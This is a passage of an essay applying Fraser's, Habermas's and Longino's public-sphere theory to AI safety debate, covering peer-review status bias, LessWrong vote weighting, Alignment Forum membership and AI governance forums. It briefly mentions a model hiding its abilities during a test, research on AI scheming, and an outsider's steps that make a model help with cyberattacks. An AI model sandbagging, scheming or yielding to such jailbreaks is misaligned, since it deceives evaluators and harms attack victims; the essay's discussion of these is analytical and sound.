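Fraser calls such rivals "subaltern counterpublics", separate forums formed by people whom the dominant public excludes or ignores. Her main example is the American feminist movement of the late twentieth century, which had its own journals, bookshops, publishers, research centres, conferences and festivals. Women used these forums to develop terms such as "sexual harassment" and "date rape", which they then brought into wider debate. In a single public, they would have had to find words for their experience in front of people who did not share it and had little wish to hear about it.

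According to Fraser, members of a counterpublic withdraw to it to work out what they think, and they also prepare there to address everyone else. This preparation makes it a public rather than an enclave. She admits that some counterpublics are undemocratic and that others exclude people in their own informal ways. But she considers having more of them a gain in an unequal society, because more assumptions then have to be defended in the open. She argues that even an equal society with many cultures would need several publics, and at least one more in which their members could discuss policies that affect them all.

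It is not obvious which groups in the AI debate are counterpublics. Fraser's term refers to subordinated social groups, not to every minority. Low-paid workers who label training data and people wrongly refused a benefit by an automated system would fit it better than wealthy donors or researchers with an unpopular theory. If these workers and claimants could meet only in forums devoted to catastrophic risk, they would have to present their complaints as minor cases of somebody else's problem. In a forum of their own, they could first establish what had gone wrong and what they wanted done. The danger is that people in forums on discrimination and people in forums on extinction stop answering each other, and then neither group has to defend its assumptions.

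*Feminism, Capitalism, and Critique* lists four ideas from Fraser's essay that theorists of deliberative democracy now generally accept: attention to inequality in discussion, several contesting publics instead of one, a place for self-interest within limits set by fairness and rights, and the view that civil society and the state overlap. The place for self-interest matters for AI because a person who fears losing a job to an AI system can say so without having to present the fear as a concern for humanity.

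### Contesting decisions about AI

The legal scholars Cohen and Suzor (2024) make a similar criticism of AI companies in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*. They begin by noting that nearly every company and government says it wants AI to serve the public interest, but nobody agrees on what that requires. Companies have responded with exercises in democracy. Meta piloted citizen assemblies, Anthropic recruited 1,000 people in the United States to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, and OpenAI funded research into democratic ways to govern AI.

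Cohen and Suzor see two main ways such exercises can exclude people. The participants may not represent everyone affected, which is especially hard to avoid with a general-purpose model whose uses keep changing. The agenda may also be too narrow. Interviews with people who work on AI suggest that companies usually ask for quick comments on a limited question and seldom involve the public in deciding what to build. The company selects the questions and judges whether the answers are feasible. A consensus reached this way can hide the fact that someone with a serious objection was left out or that the serious question was never discussed. Voting does not solve the problem. A majority may fail to recognise a harm that falls mostly on a small group, and giving more weight to strongly held preferences does not restrain a majority that strongly opposes fair treatment.

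Their remedy is public contestability, meaning that people outside a company can challenge its decisions and that the company has reason to respond. It has three conditions:

1. affected people can organise, so that they can pool money, knowledge and experience
2. power is divided, so that no single body controls every decision
3. the public has information from sources other than the company.

Cohen and Suzor do not want all contestation to pass through official channels such as courts and ombudsmen. They mention activists in San Francisco who disabled driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They also accept that not every decision should be open to contestation by the same people or to the same degree.

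Supporters of mass politics go further and object to small citizen panels as such. They argue that parties, trade unions and social movements can keep up the pressure after a discussion ends, while panel members go home. The Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind, is an extreme case because its participants never have to argue with one another. They write down their opinions, language models draft statements that the whole group might support, and the participants rate and criticise the drafts. In experiments, participants preferred the resulting statements to those written by human mediators.

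This last criticism has some support in Habermas. His coffee-house public consisted of people who met regularly and whom no authority had selected, so a panel that a company appoints for a weekend does not fit his account well. But mass organisations also have weaknesses, since they have leaders and interests to protect, and a panel can include people whom no union or party represents.

Contestability adds something the 1962 criteria lack. Members of a forum could disregard status, admit everyone and question a company's most important decisions, and the company could still ignore them. But the ability to challenge a decision is unequally distributed too. A developer with a large legal department can contest a safety rule more easily than a group of residents can contest the developer. Someone still has to judge which challenges are justified, which requires hearing the arguments on their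 merits. Cohen and Suzor want contestation alongside participation and deliberation, so contestability works better as an additional standard than as a replacement.

### Habermas's reply

Habermas answered his critics in "Further Reflections on the Public Sphere" (1992). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that he admitted neglecting the publics of the common people. He came to accept that a society may contain many overlapping public spheres, each with its own community and topics, as long as arguments can pass between them. He thus conceded most of Fraser's second point.

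Habermas granted that the exclusion of women had shaped the character of the bourgeois public, and that later generations could not correct this just by admitting them. But he denied that this made the ideal worthless. He contrasted this exclusion with the kind Michel Foucault described, in which insiders and outsiders have no common language. The bourgeois public claimed to be open to everyone, which gave the labour and feminist movements terms in which to attack it. Those movements then changed the public sphere from within.

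The philosopher María Pía Lara makes a feminist case for the same view in *Habermas's Concept of the Public Sphere and the New Feminist Agenda* (2019). She argues that the norm of publicity, which demands openness and accountability, allowed women and other excluded groups to claim a place in public life. She sees the same norm at work in the #MeToo movement, where women exposed abuse that powerful men had kept secret. She thinks the struggle continues and regards secrecy and freedom from accountability as privileges that many men still have.

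This reply succeeds against the charge that the criteria are only a tool of domination, because suffragists could use them too. The reply does not fully answer Fraser's argument about bracketing. A woman turned away from a coffee house could point to a rule and say that it was unjust, but the nurse whose post the members dismissed as badly argued has no such rule to point to and may not know why nobody replied. Habermas saw part of this problem in 1962. Goode, in *Excavations*, quotes him as saying that the freedom to express an opinion and start a newspaper does not by itself secure a genuine public opinion, because people no longer meet on an equal footing.

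Open entry rules are therefore not enough to answer Fraser's objection to an AI safety forum. Its connections to other forums also matter. A forum that admits few outsiders but whose members regularly answer outside criticism may contribute more to public debate than a larger one whose members answer only each other.

### Longino and tempered equality

The second objection starts from claims that listeners cannot check. If an evaluator reports that a model hid its abilities during a test, readers who cannot repeat the test need to know whether the evaluator is good at designing such tests. Time is also limited, and a forum that gave every objection an equal hearing could spend most of it on mistakes that specialists had corrected years before. On this view, people who ignore a speaker's standing discard evidence about whether the speaker is right.

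The philosopher of science Helen Longino offers the most careful version of this idea. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she argues that scientific knowledge depends on criticism within a community, because individuals rarely notice their own background assumptions. She sets four norms for such a community:

- it has recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and values criticism as well as new results
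- its members respond to criticism, so that what the community believes can change over time
- it has public standards to which critics can appeal, and which are themselves open to criticism
- it practises tempered equality of intellectual authority.

Longino's "tempered equality" means that everyone may criticise, but people can have more or less intellectual authority depending on their tested competence. Social position and economic power must not decide whose views the community takes seriously. Longino earlier wrote simply of "equality", and added "tempered" because people differ in what they know. She also argues that science lost criticism it needed when it excluded women and racial minorities, so the exclusion was an intellectual failure as well as a social one.

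Longino's view mostly agrees with Habermas's rule of disregarding status. Neither would let a count's rank settle an argument about a novel. They differ when the argument alone is not enough. A strict reading of Habermas then leaves the listener with nothing else to go on, while Longino allows the listener to give provisional weight to a person with a good record, as most people do when they consult a doctor. That seems a sensible amendment for AI safety, where so much of the evidence is hard to reproduce.

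### Himmelreich's case against wider participation

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who works on technology and public policy, opposes broad participation more directly. In "Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2022), he raises five objections to calls for the public to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment.

1. The demand rests on weak grounds, because the use of AI does not in general create the kind of power that needs democratic approval.
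2. It is partly redundant, since laws, regulators and other institutions already govern much of what AI systems do.
3. Participation takes time and money, and this burden can itself be unjust.
4. Participants may concentrate on some moral problems and overlook others.
5. Participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it.

Himmelreich wants to make the administrative bodies that carry out collective decisions more democratic, rather than ask citizens to make more decisions themselves.

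His third objection is persuasive, and Fraser could agree with it. People with two jobs cannot attend long consultations, so a demand for constant participation gives more influence to those with free time. His first objection is much less convincing for frontier developers than for developers of ordinary software, since people cannot opt out of the effects of a dangerous model. His second objection depends on whether existing institutions can keep up with the technology, which is part of the dispute.

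More importantly, Himmelreich is writing about who should share in decisions, while the 1962 criteria are about who may argue. One can believe that a specialist agency should decide whether to license a model and that anyone should be free to criticise its reasons. Outside criticism will probably improve the agency's decisions. His paper therefore gives good grounds for limiting public consultations, but hardly any for ignoring a sound objection because it comes from someone without an institutional position.

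### What the art critic adds

Habermas's history of the public sphere contains a model for expertise without rank. A small circle of collectors, who combined social privilege with specialised knowledge, had controlled taste until the Paris exhibitions ended that control. The public still needed people who understood painting, and a new figure, the art critic, took over that role. The philosopher Denis Diderot, an early and important critic, reviewed the exhibitions for a newsletter from 1759.

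In Habermas's account, the critic both spoke for the public and educated it. He recognised no authority except the better argument. He could turn against the public when it followed fashion or dogma, but he did so by appealing to the judgement that even badly informed people possess. His expertise, Habermas writes, "only held good until countermanded". Unlike a judge's ruling, which binds the parties whether or not it convinces them, a critic's verdict bound nobody, and any visitor to an exhibition could look at the painting and disagree.

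AI safety debate needs to separate knowledge from privilege. A person's standing in that debate usually has several sources, which deserve different treatment.

| Source of standing | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Likely access to models and internal results, and a possible conflict of interest | That a claim is correct |
| Fame | That many people have heard of the speaker | Skill on the question at hand |
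| Office | Responsibility for a decision | Knowledge of the subject |
| Tested competence | A record of sound work on similar questions | Authority over other questions, or immunity from a good objection |

Suppose the head of safety at a large developer says that a model reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks, and an unknown student publishes steps that make it comply. The student's steps count for more than the executive's position or fame, because others can try them. If the student had only a general suspicion, listeners could reasonably prefer the word of someone who had tested many models well, because of that experience and regardless of fame, until better evidence came along.

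This solution has two difficulties. The first is that people need opportunities to prove their competence. A researcher outside the large companies may never get the access needed to build a record, so tested competence still depends on employment. Fraser's objection then applies in a new form, because listeners believe they are rewarding skill when they are partly rewarding access. A forum can reduce this effect by judging newcomers on tasks that anyone can attempt, such as finding an error in a published evaluation.

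The second point is that competence has limits that are easy to forget. Someone who knows how to train a large model does not necessarily know how much risk a society should accept from it. That is a question of values, which other citizens have as much right to judge. Nor does anyone have a tested record of predicting catastrophes caused by superhuman AI, since none has occurred. A good record in machine learning is relevant to such forecasts but cannot settle them.

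The comparison with art is imperfect too. An ordinary visitor could look at the same picture as Diderot and reject his judgment, but hardly anyone outside a developer can examine an unreleased model. Expertise that no one can challenge differs from the critic's and begins to resemble the authority of a judge whose rulings cannot be appealed.

### When a discussion may be closed

An accurate description of a weakness can help a company repair a system, but it can also help a criminal attack it, and nobody can take the description back once it is public. This is the basic case for discussing hazardous findings in closed groups. Software security has long followed a similar practice, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and the developer gets time to fix it before it is published. Closed groups also let experts discuss a dangerous capability in detail, which they could not do in public.

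Letting each researcher decide alone whether to publish has a further drawback, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. If ten people independently hold the same finding, one who underestimates the danger can make it public even if the other nine would have kept it secret. A shared discussion before publication lets the more cautious researchers explain their reasons, and it can correct them if they are exaggerating.

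Secrecy has served different purposes, however. The secret societies in Habermas's history hid from princes to protect themselves. *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* also describes the "secrets of state" that princes used to protect their power from the people they ruled, and the new public demanded openness in response. A closed group on AI hazards may protect the public from misuse, but a developer can use the same group to protect itself from embarrassment, and the two uses look alike from outside.

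Publishing the rules for closure is the most promising way to tell justified closure from hidden exclusion. In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that a government may sometimes keep a policy secret, but only if the decision to allow such secrecy is open to public debate. Immanuel Kant had proposed a related test, under which a principle affecting other people's rights is wrong if it would fail once they knew of it. A rule such as "we withhold instructions that would help someone build a weapon" passes, but "we withhold results that would delay the launch" does not, and no company would announce it. Lara connects Kant's concern with Hannah Arendt's description of the bad citizen as someone who secretly makes an exception for himself.

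For AI safety, a legitimate rule would have to state what kinds of finding justify closure, who decides, who may attend, how long the secrecy lasts and how an outsider can appeal. Habermas's 1962 proposals for parties and interest groups suggest that the rule should also require openness about the group itself. As Goode recounts, Habermas wanted these organisations to open their internal affairs to scrutiny and disclose where their money came from and how they used it. A group that must keep a technical finding secret can still disclose who its members are and who pays them.

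Public rules are not enough, because a company can publish a reasonable rule and apply it to whatever it dislikes. Someone independent of the company has to see the closed cases and be free to say whether the company followed the rule. The company should also keep secret only what the danger requires. The exact method for making a model produce something harmful can stay secret, but everyone should be able to know that the model is capable of it and debate whether the company should release the model.

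## Whether arguments are judged apart from who makes them

Researchers can test disregard of status more directly than Habermas's other criteria. They can show an author's name to some readers, hide it from others and compare their verdicts on the same work. Most such experiments have used peer review, in which specialists judge a paper before a conference or journal accepts it. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, so the evidence about them comes from their rules, their users' reports and studies of similar sites.

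### Experiments with authors' names

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and employers and two who could not. Seeing these details multiplied the odds of a favourable score by 1.63 if an author was famous, 1.58 if an author worked at a top university, and 2.10 if an author worked at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook. If a paper had a 30% chance of a favourable score from a reviewer who could not see these details, multiplying the odds by 2.10 would raise that chance to about 47%.

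Names also affected which papers reviewers wanted to read. Before papers were assigned, reviewers who could see authors' names volunteered to review 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for those who couldn't. The reviewers who saw names also favoured papers from top universities and companies.

To separate fame from quality, Tomkins and colleagues judged each paper's quality by its scores from the reviewers who did not see names, but two such reviewers of the same paper agreed only modestly (a correlation of 0.38). If famous authors write better papers, the estimated effect of fame could include some of the quality that these scores missed. The experiment also stopped before the reviewers discussed the papers and the organisers made their decisions.

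In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem of measuring quality by sending reviewers the same paper, written by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A finance journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. The main comparison covers 313 reviews by people who agreed to take part before they saw any author's name.

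| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher ratings for whether the data supported the conclusions, which they could check in the manuscript. This is strong evidence that a name can change how people judge an argument. The size of the effect is harder to generalise, because the experiment used one paper and an extreme difference in fame, and reviewers may have inferred more from the two names than a difference in reputation.

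Other experiments found much less bias. At a 2023 conference on theoretical computer science, reviewers learned the authors' names only after submitting a first review, which they could then revise. *The role of author identities in peer review* (Shah, 2023) found that reviewers changed the overall score in 7.1% of 451 reviews, and that these changes had no significant link to the rank of the authors' institutions. Reviewers may be reluctant to change a judgement they have already made, so hiding names during the first reading could be enough to remove much of the effect. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts*, an experiment across several disciplines, found little bias.

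Reviewers in one experiment apparently learned little from authors' names that they could not learn from the submissions. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) compared reviews with and without names for 530 conference submissions and found that both predicted eventual publication about equally well. This weakens one possible defence of visible names, that a good reputation is evidence of good work. Visible names also favoured senior co-authors, though hiding them did not remove every disparity.

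### Machine learning conferences

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the main conferences in machine learning, the field that includes most technical AI safety research. It hides authors' names from reviewers but lets authors post their papers online beforehand, so a reviewer can often find out who wrote a paper. Researchers can therefore compare submissions with easily identifiable authors to the rest.

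In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ratings for more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026, with and without a public preprint that revealed the authors. In both groups, ratings rose with the prestige of the authors' institutions, which may only mean that those authors wrote better papers. Ratings rose faster when a preprint had revealed the authors, but the additional rise from the least to the most prestigious institutions was at most about 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Zhao and colleagues treat this figure as an upper bound because authors who posted preprints also tended to come from more prestigious institutions.

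Five AI models then rated 600 of the papers several times, with only the description of the author changing. Four of the models scored the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when its author was described as a senior researcher with over 100,000 citations than when the author was described as a little-known researcher. Handing reviews to AI would therefore not by itself stop an author's status from affecting them.

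Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, studied the next stage, when a senior reviewer called an area chair decides on papers with middling scores. Among 10,416 borderline submissions to ICLR between 2019 and 2025, papers without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted slightly less often than other papers with the same scores. The gap was 3.4 percentage points where a preprint had revealed the authors and 0.2 points where none had. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, they found the disparity in the area chairs' decisions and not in the reviewers' scores.

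Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether area chairs held less prestigious authors to a higher standard. If they did, those authors' papers should have done better afterwards than other papers that received the same decision, whether accepted or rejected. No such pattern held up across 27 tests, which used measures such as citations and the venue that eventually published a rejected paper. One explanation is that area chairs used an institution's prestige as a clue to quality, and that it was accurate on average.

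A reviewer who treats an author's employer as a clue to quality breaks the rule of disregarding status, even if the clue is accurate. An author at a little-known university loses a close decision because of how other people at such universities usually perform, and the author cannot change that average by making a better argument. Longino's tempered equality would let a reviewer give some weight to the author's own record, but an employer's name is a poor substitute for that record.

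Anonymity also protects reviewers. In November 2025, a fault in OpenReview, the website that ICLR uses for peer review, let outsiders collect the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for more than 10,000 papers, about 45% of the conference. According to ICLR, someone posted comments on 600 papers identifying their reviewers, and third parties harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers reset the scores to what they were before the discussion began and gave every paper a new area chair. ICLR (2026) later reported that reviewers had felt pressured to change their scores, but that the overall relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in earlier years. The attack shows why someone who criticises a powerful author may need to stay anonymous. Fixing the software may not be enough, since *ECHO* (2026) found that the text that conferences routinely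 publish during peer review can also weaken reviewers' anonymity.

### How LessWrong weighs votes

On LessWrong, readers normally see the author's name and vote posts and comments up or down. The total, called karma, affects how prominently the site displays a contribution. It also adds to the author's personal karma, which gives the author's future votes more weight.

Under the scale LessWrong introduced in 2018, an ordinary vote counts for one point from a newcomer and two from a user with at least 1,000 karma. Users can also cast a strong vote, whose weight rises further with karma.

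| Voter's karma | Weight of a strong vote |
|---|---|
| Below 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 500,000 | 16 (the maximum) |

Suppose eight newcomers, each with less than 10 karma, vote for a post that criticises a view popular on the site, giving it eight points. A long-standing user with 10,000 karma then casts a strong vote against it, and the total falls to minus one. If that user had cast an ordinary vote, the post would still have six points. The newcomers cannot offset this with strong votes, because their strong votes also count for one point.

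There is a reasonable case for weighting votes by karma. It makes it harder for someone to swing a vote by opening many new accounts. Weight also grows much more slowly than karma, so going from 100 to 10,000 karma only triples the weight of a strong vote. And karma has to come from other users, whereas X sells greater visibility to its subscribers.

Karma is a poor measure of competence on any particular question. It accumulates across all subjects, so a user who earned it with popular essays on productivity also gets a heavier vote on a proof about AI systems. It also rewards posting often and staying a long time. And users with heavier votes have more influence over who gains karma next, which could preserve the tastes of the early members even if nobody intended it.

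Users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, which has used the same software, have made related criticisms. One complained that an upvote could mean that the reader agreed, found the evidence strong, wanted to encourage the author or belonged to the same faction. This user sampled 20 high-karma posts and estimated that such a post had about a 30% chance of containing significant reasoning problems, with a wide margin of error. Others pointed out that posts on community affairs, about which everyone has an opinion, attract more karma than specialised research. A participant in alignment research who mostly stayed away from LessWrong did not want karma to pull their research taste towards the site's average.

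LessWrong's separate agreement vote addresses the first of these complaints. Readers can vote separately on whether a comment is worthwhile and whether they agree with it, and only the first vote affects karma. An unpopular objection can then have high karma and a negative agreement score, so its author does not lose standing for disagreeing with the majority. This helps only if readers keep the two judgements apart. It also does not reduce the influence of authors' names, because readers can see who wrote the comment when they cast both votes.

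Evidence from voting on LessWrong is mixed. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) found that scores on LessWrong and on a Reddit debating forum depended on the type of argument. Personal and anecdotal comments scored well, which is somewhat encouraging for outsiders who argue from experience, but LessWrong users marked down inductive arguments. The study did not test whether the same argument scored better under a well-known name.

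*Identity effects in social media* tested how usernames affect voting, though on a site similar to Reddit and not in AI safety debate. Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues (2023) randomly hid or showed the usernames on nearly 350,000 comments over 89 weeks. According to *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media, Taylor et al. (2023)*, by Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024), visible names accounted for 28% to 61% of the variation in voting linked to commenters' output, reputation and habit of returning votes. Some of a well-known commenter's advantage therefore came from being recognised rather than from the comment itself.

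Early votes may matter even more than their weight suggests. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reported that when researchers added votes at random to posts and comments on Reddit, other users followed those votes and changed the later scores. If LessWrong users behave similarly, a strong vote from an established member soon after publication could influence many later readers.

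### Who becomes a member of the Alignment Forum

The AI Alignment Forum screens people more strictly. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, a candidate must first gain "significant trust" from existing members, usually by posting a lot of excellent alignment research on LessWrong.

It makes sense that professional alignment work alone does not qualify someone for membership, because members also act as curators and the forum needs to be able to trust their judgement as well as their research. A job title shows only that an employer trusted someone, and the employer may have wanted different skills. The rule removes the advantage of one important kind of status, since an unemployed student with excellent posts has a route to membership that an executive with no posts lacks.

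Members judge the posts, and they are likely to recognise quality most easily in work that resembles their own. One critic who went through the member list thought it represented a particular viewpoint much better than it did the whole field of AI alignment. The critic also argued that giving members separate badges and karma scores makes it hard for readers to ignore who has high status. Someone whose research uses unfamiliar methods may fail to gain trust for that reason, and would find it hard to prove that the quality of the work was not the problem.

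### Trust within the community and criticism from outside

Before anyone votes, personal connections can also determine who gets heard. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied four activities of the AI safety community: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other, so that overlapping groups have become one community with shared values and methods. In such a community, a reputation earned on a forum can help someone get a job or a prize, which then adds to the reputation. The study describes how the community maintains itself but does not measure whether its members misjudge strangers' arguments.

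In an example from hiring reported by Transformer, Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said that it was much easier to deal with people he already knew, because he first had to vet a stranger who applied. Preferring acquaintances is an understandable way to save time, but it puts strangers at a disadvantage. The AI professor David Krueger said that one reason researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at the usual machine learning venues was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Researchers on language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, rediscover existing methods because they do not engage with academic venues.

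In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the British government's AI Security Institute, criticised research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own. They compared it with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when researchers saw language in behaviour that might have had simpler causes, such as copying the trainer. According to Transformer, they also warned that a small, close-knit group had written most of the work on scheming and might be inclined to over-interpret its results.

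The two parts of this criticism need different replies under Habermas's criterion of disregard of status. The group's membership is a reason to check its results, but defenders can fairly say that it cannot show a result is wrong. The charge of over-interpretation is about evidence, so pointing to the researchers' sincerity or experience does not answer it. An adequate reply would test simpler explanations in new experiments, or show that earlier experiments had already excluded them. The case is also a lenient test of openness to outsiders, since a government institute can expect more attention than an unknown critic.

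*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) suggests that independent checks are rare. In its pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an outside replication, audit or adversarial test of its central claim, although nine discussed remaining risks or limitations. The study can't give a precise rate because the sample was small and one person coded every paper, and some of the papers may have been checked after publication.

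As a remedy, Navaie proposed a code of eight principles in July 2026, including independent verification and a structured record of uncertainties. Conferences, funders and laboratories would score papers against it on three levels, with a disclosure scale for hazardous or commercially confidential material. The code draws on the sociologist Robert Merton's norm of universalism, that method matters more than authority. In a trial on eight papers, the scoring was fairly consistent (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 means perfect agreement).

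Such a code could indirectly reduce the influence of rank. Readers need to rely less on an author's reputation when they can see that someone independent has repeated the test. But the code covers how research claims are documented, so it would not change the weight of votes on a forum or require anyone to answer a stranger. Laboratories might also choose verifiers they already know.

### How to distinguish competence from rank

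LessWrong's voting weights and the Alignment Forum's membership rules both reward past contributions instead of job titles. In that sense they come closer to tracking competence than a reviewer impressed by a famous employer. But both depend on approval from earlier members, and it is an open question whether that approval goes to people who are usually right or to people the community already likes.

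A field experiment could help show how readers use an author's reputation. LessWrong could hide the author's name and karma on new AI posts from a random half of its readers, as Taylor and colleagues did with comments, and count each group's votes separately. Specialists from inside and outside the community, who also could not see the authors' names, would rate how sound each post was. Readers would be using reputation as a sign of competence if names raised the scores mainly of posts that the specialists rated highly, but rewarding rank if names raised the scores of weak posts just as much.

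LessWrong could test the weighting of votes without an experiment, by recounting old votes with one point for each voter and checking whether the weighted or unweighted ranking agrees better with the specialists. Hiding names would be harder on the Alignment Forum. Most of the reviewers in Shah's study reported having no idea who had written a paper, but many of the forum's members would recognise an author from the argument alone, because they are few and read one another regularly.

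## Who can take part, what can be questioned and who sees the evidence

Hiding authors' names helps only people who are already in the discussion. Habermas's other two criteria concern who may join and what they may question. In practice, a person needs the right to speak, a say in the agenda and access to the facts. A forum can grant one of these and withhold the others. For example, a critic may get five minutes to comment on a question that a company chose, about test results that only the company has seen.

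### An invited forum and a more open one

In 2023 the majority leader of the US Senate, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues held nine AI Insight Forums to prepare senators for writing laws on AI. The forums were invitation-only and closed to the press and public. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman came to the first, along with trade union leaders and civil rights advocates. Senators could question them only in writing, and some, including Elizabeth Warren, objected to meeting in private. More than 150 people took part in the series.

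The only critics of the industry present were those the organisers had picked. The organisers released participants' written statements, so outsiders could read prepared positions but not learn how anyone had answered a challenge. Executives may speak more frankly in private, as a defender could argue, but the public had no way to check whether they did.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was much larger and more open. But the United Nations did not admit individuals who didn't represent an organisation. Companies, universities and civil society groups had to upload a signed nomination letter on official letterhead, and the organisers reviewed every registration. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, announced a livestream, so everyone else could watch online.

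The United Nations reports that more than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and representatives of more than 1,000 "stakeholder entities". EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts the number of participants at more than 4,200. Neither total shows how many came from civil society. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the 1,000 entities also include companies, universities, technical bodies and international organisations. The organisers could easily publish a breakdown, because they recorded every participant's affiliation.

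Civil society did have a visible role. APC, an international network of groups working on internet rights, gave a keynote address at a plenary session (APC, 2026). A state and a non-state representative co-chaired each of the four thematic discussions. The organisers also paid travel costs for selected participants from developing countries and published the names of the donors.

The United Nations accepted written submissions from individuals as well as organisations, and received 1,532. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that civil society sent the largest share and that more than half came from Asia and Africa. A nurse with evidence about a faulty diagnostic system could have written to the Dialogue, but would have needed a nomination letter to attend in person. LessWrong is moderated but does not require a nomination letter.

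### What a seat at the UN Dialogue was worth

Participants had some influence over the agenda. The General Assembly had fixed seven themes in the resolution that created the Dialogue, but the organisers used the submissions and consultations to develop subtopics and questions within them. Under the UN's own definition, inclusion also means that contributors have a genuine opportunity "to see those contributions reflected in outcomes". That is a demanding standard for a meeting that negotiates nothing. The only concluding document was a summary in which the two co-chairs gave their own observations. The submissions are online, so a researcher could compare them with the summary to see whose concerns it included.

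Governments did not always address the subjects on the programme. One of the four thematic discussions was about human rights, but EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay did mention human rights. Governments also said very little about where states should deal with AI development that threatens peace or security. The most promising common theme was access to the technology.

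The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the inclusiveness that gives any such process legitimacy also makes agreement harder. This is a more serious problem for a negotiation than for a debate, since Habermas's criteria require people to answer one another but not to agree. Having many participants makes answering one another harder too. If each of the 163 delegations had spoken for three minutes, their statements would have taken more than eight hours of a two-day meeting.

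Five civil society coalitions assessed the Dialogue afterwards and recommended ways to make later sessions more inclusive and effective, according to CADE's *Civil society groups call for more inclusive approach to global AI governance*. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, the coalitions asked governments to secure meaningful participation for civil society when helping countries build the capacity to govern AI. The next session, in New York in May 2027, will show whether the organisers change anything in response.

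### Citizens deliberating for AI companies

A sponsor can recruit participants itself instead of relying on whoever turns up. In November 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. The partner companies were Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the participants as nationally representative samples of the two countries.

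The lab used Deliberative Polling, a method for learning what people think after they have considered a subject, which may differ from what they would tell a telephone pollster. Participants received briefing materials, talked in small groups on an online platform and questioned experts.

A representative sample has clear advantages over an open forum. Dahlberg's Minnesota list shows how a few people can dominate when everyone may join. A sample includes people who would never have volunteered, and it limits the burden that Himmelreich objected to, because only a few hundred people have to give up their time. But someone with a strong objection cannot simply turn up and make it.

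The companies had more influence over the agenda than the participants did. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* says the forum would cover complex questions the industry was considering as it developed agents. The lab's *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents* says participants would receive options with their trade-offs. The guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* were how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them.

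Both questions presuppose that companies will build agents. Someone who thought that no company should yet sell an agent with access to a bank account could ask for stricter safeguards, but the forum was not designed to decide whether to delay the product. Cohen and Suzor criticised this kind of narrow agenda. It falls short on the criterion of common concern because the companies kept control over whether to release agents.

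Outside groups, including the civil liberties organisation Center for Democracy and Technology and academics at two Indian institutions, checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, also checked them, but it was not fully independent because it was advising the companies' group. Such checks can remove slanted wording and factual errors, but they cannot supply test results that a company has chosen not to disclose.

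Participants favoured agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if an agent had to protect privacy and get the user's approval before completing an action. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred that agents ask about cultural norms rather than guess them from a user's location or language.

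Stanford promised beforehand to publish the findings and hold webinars about them, and a results report has appeared. The companies promised much less. Rob Sherman, a policy executive at Meta, said that such feedback "helps inform how we innovate". The announcement also listed benefits the sponsors hoped for, including better product-market fit, users' trust, and closer relations across the industry. No public statement by Stanford or Meta commits a company to adopt a finding or explain why it rejected one.

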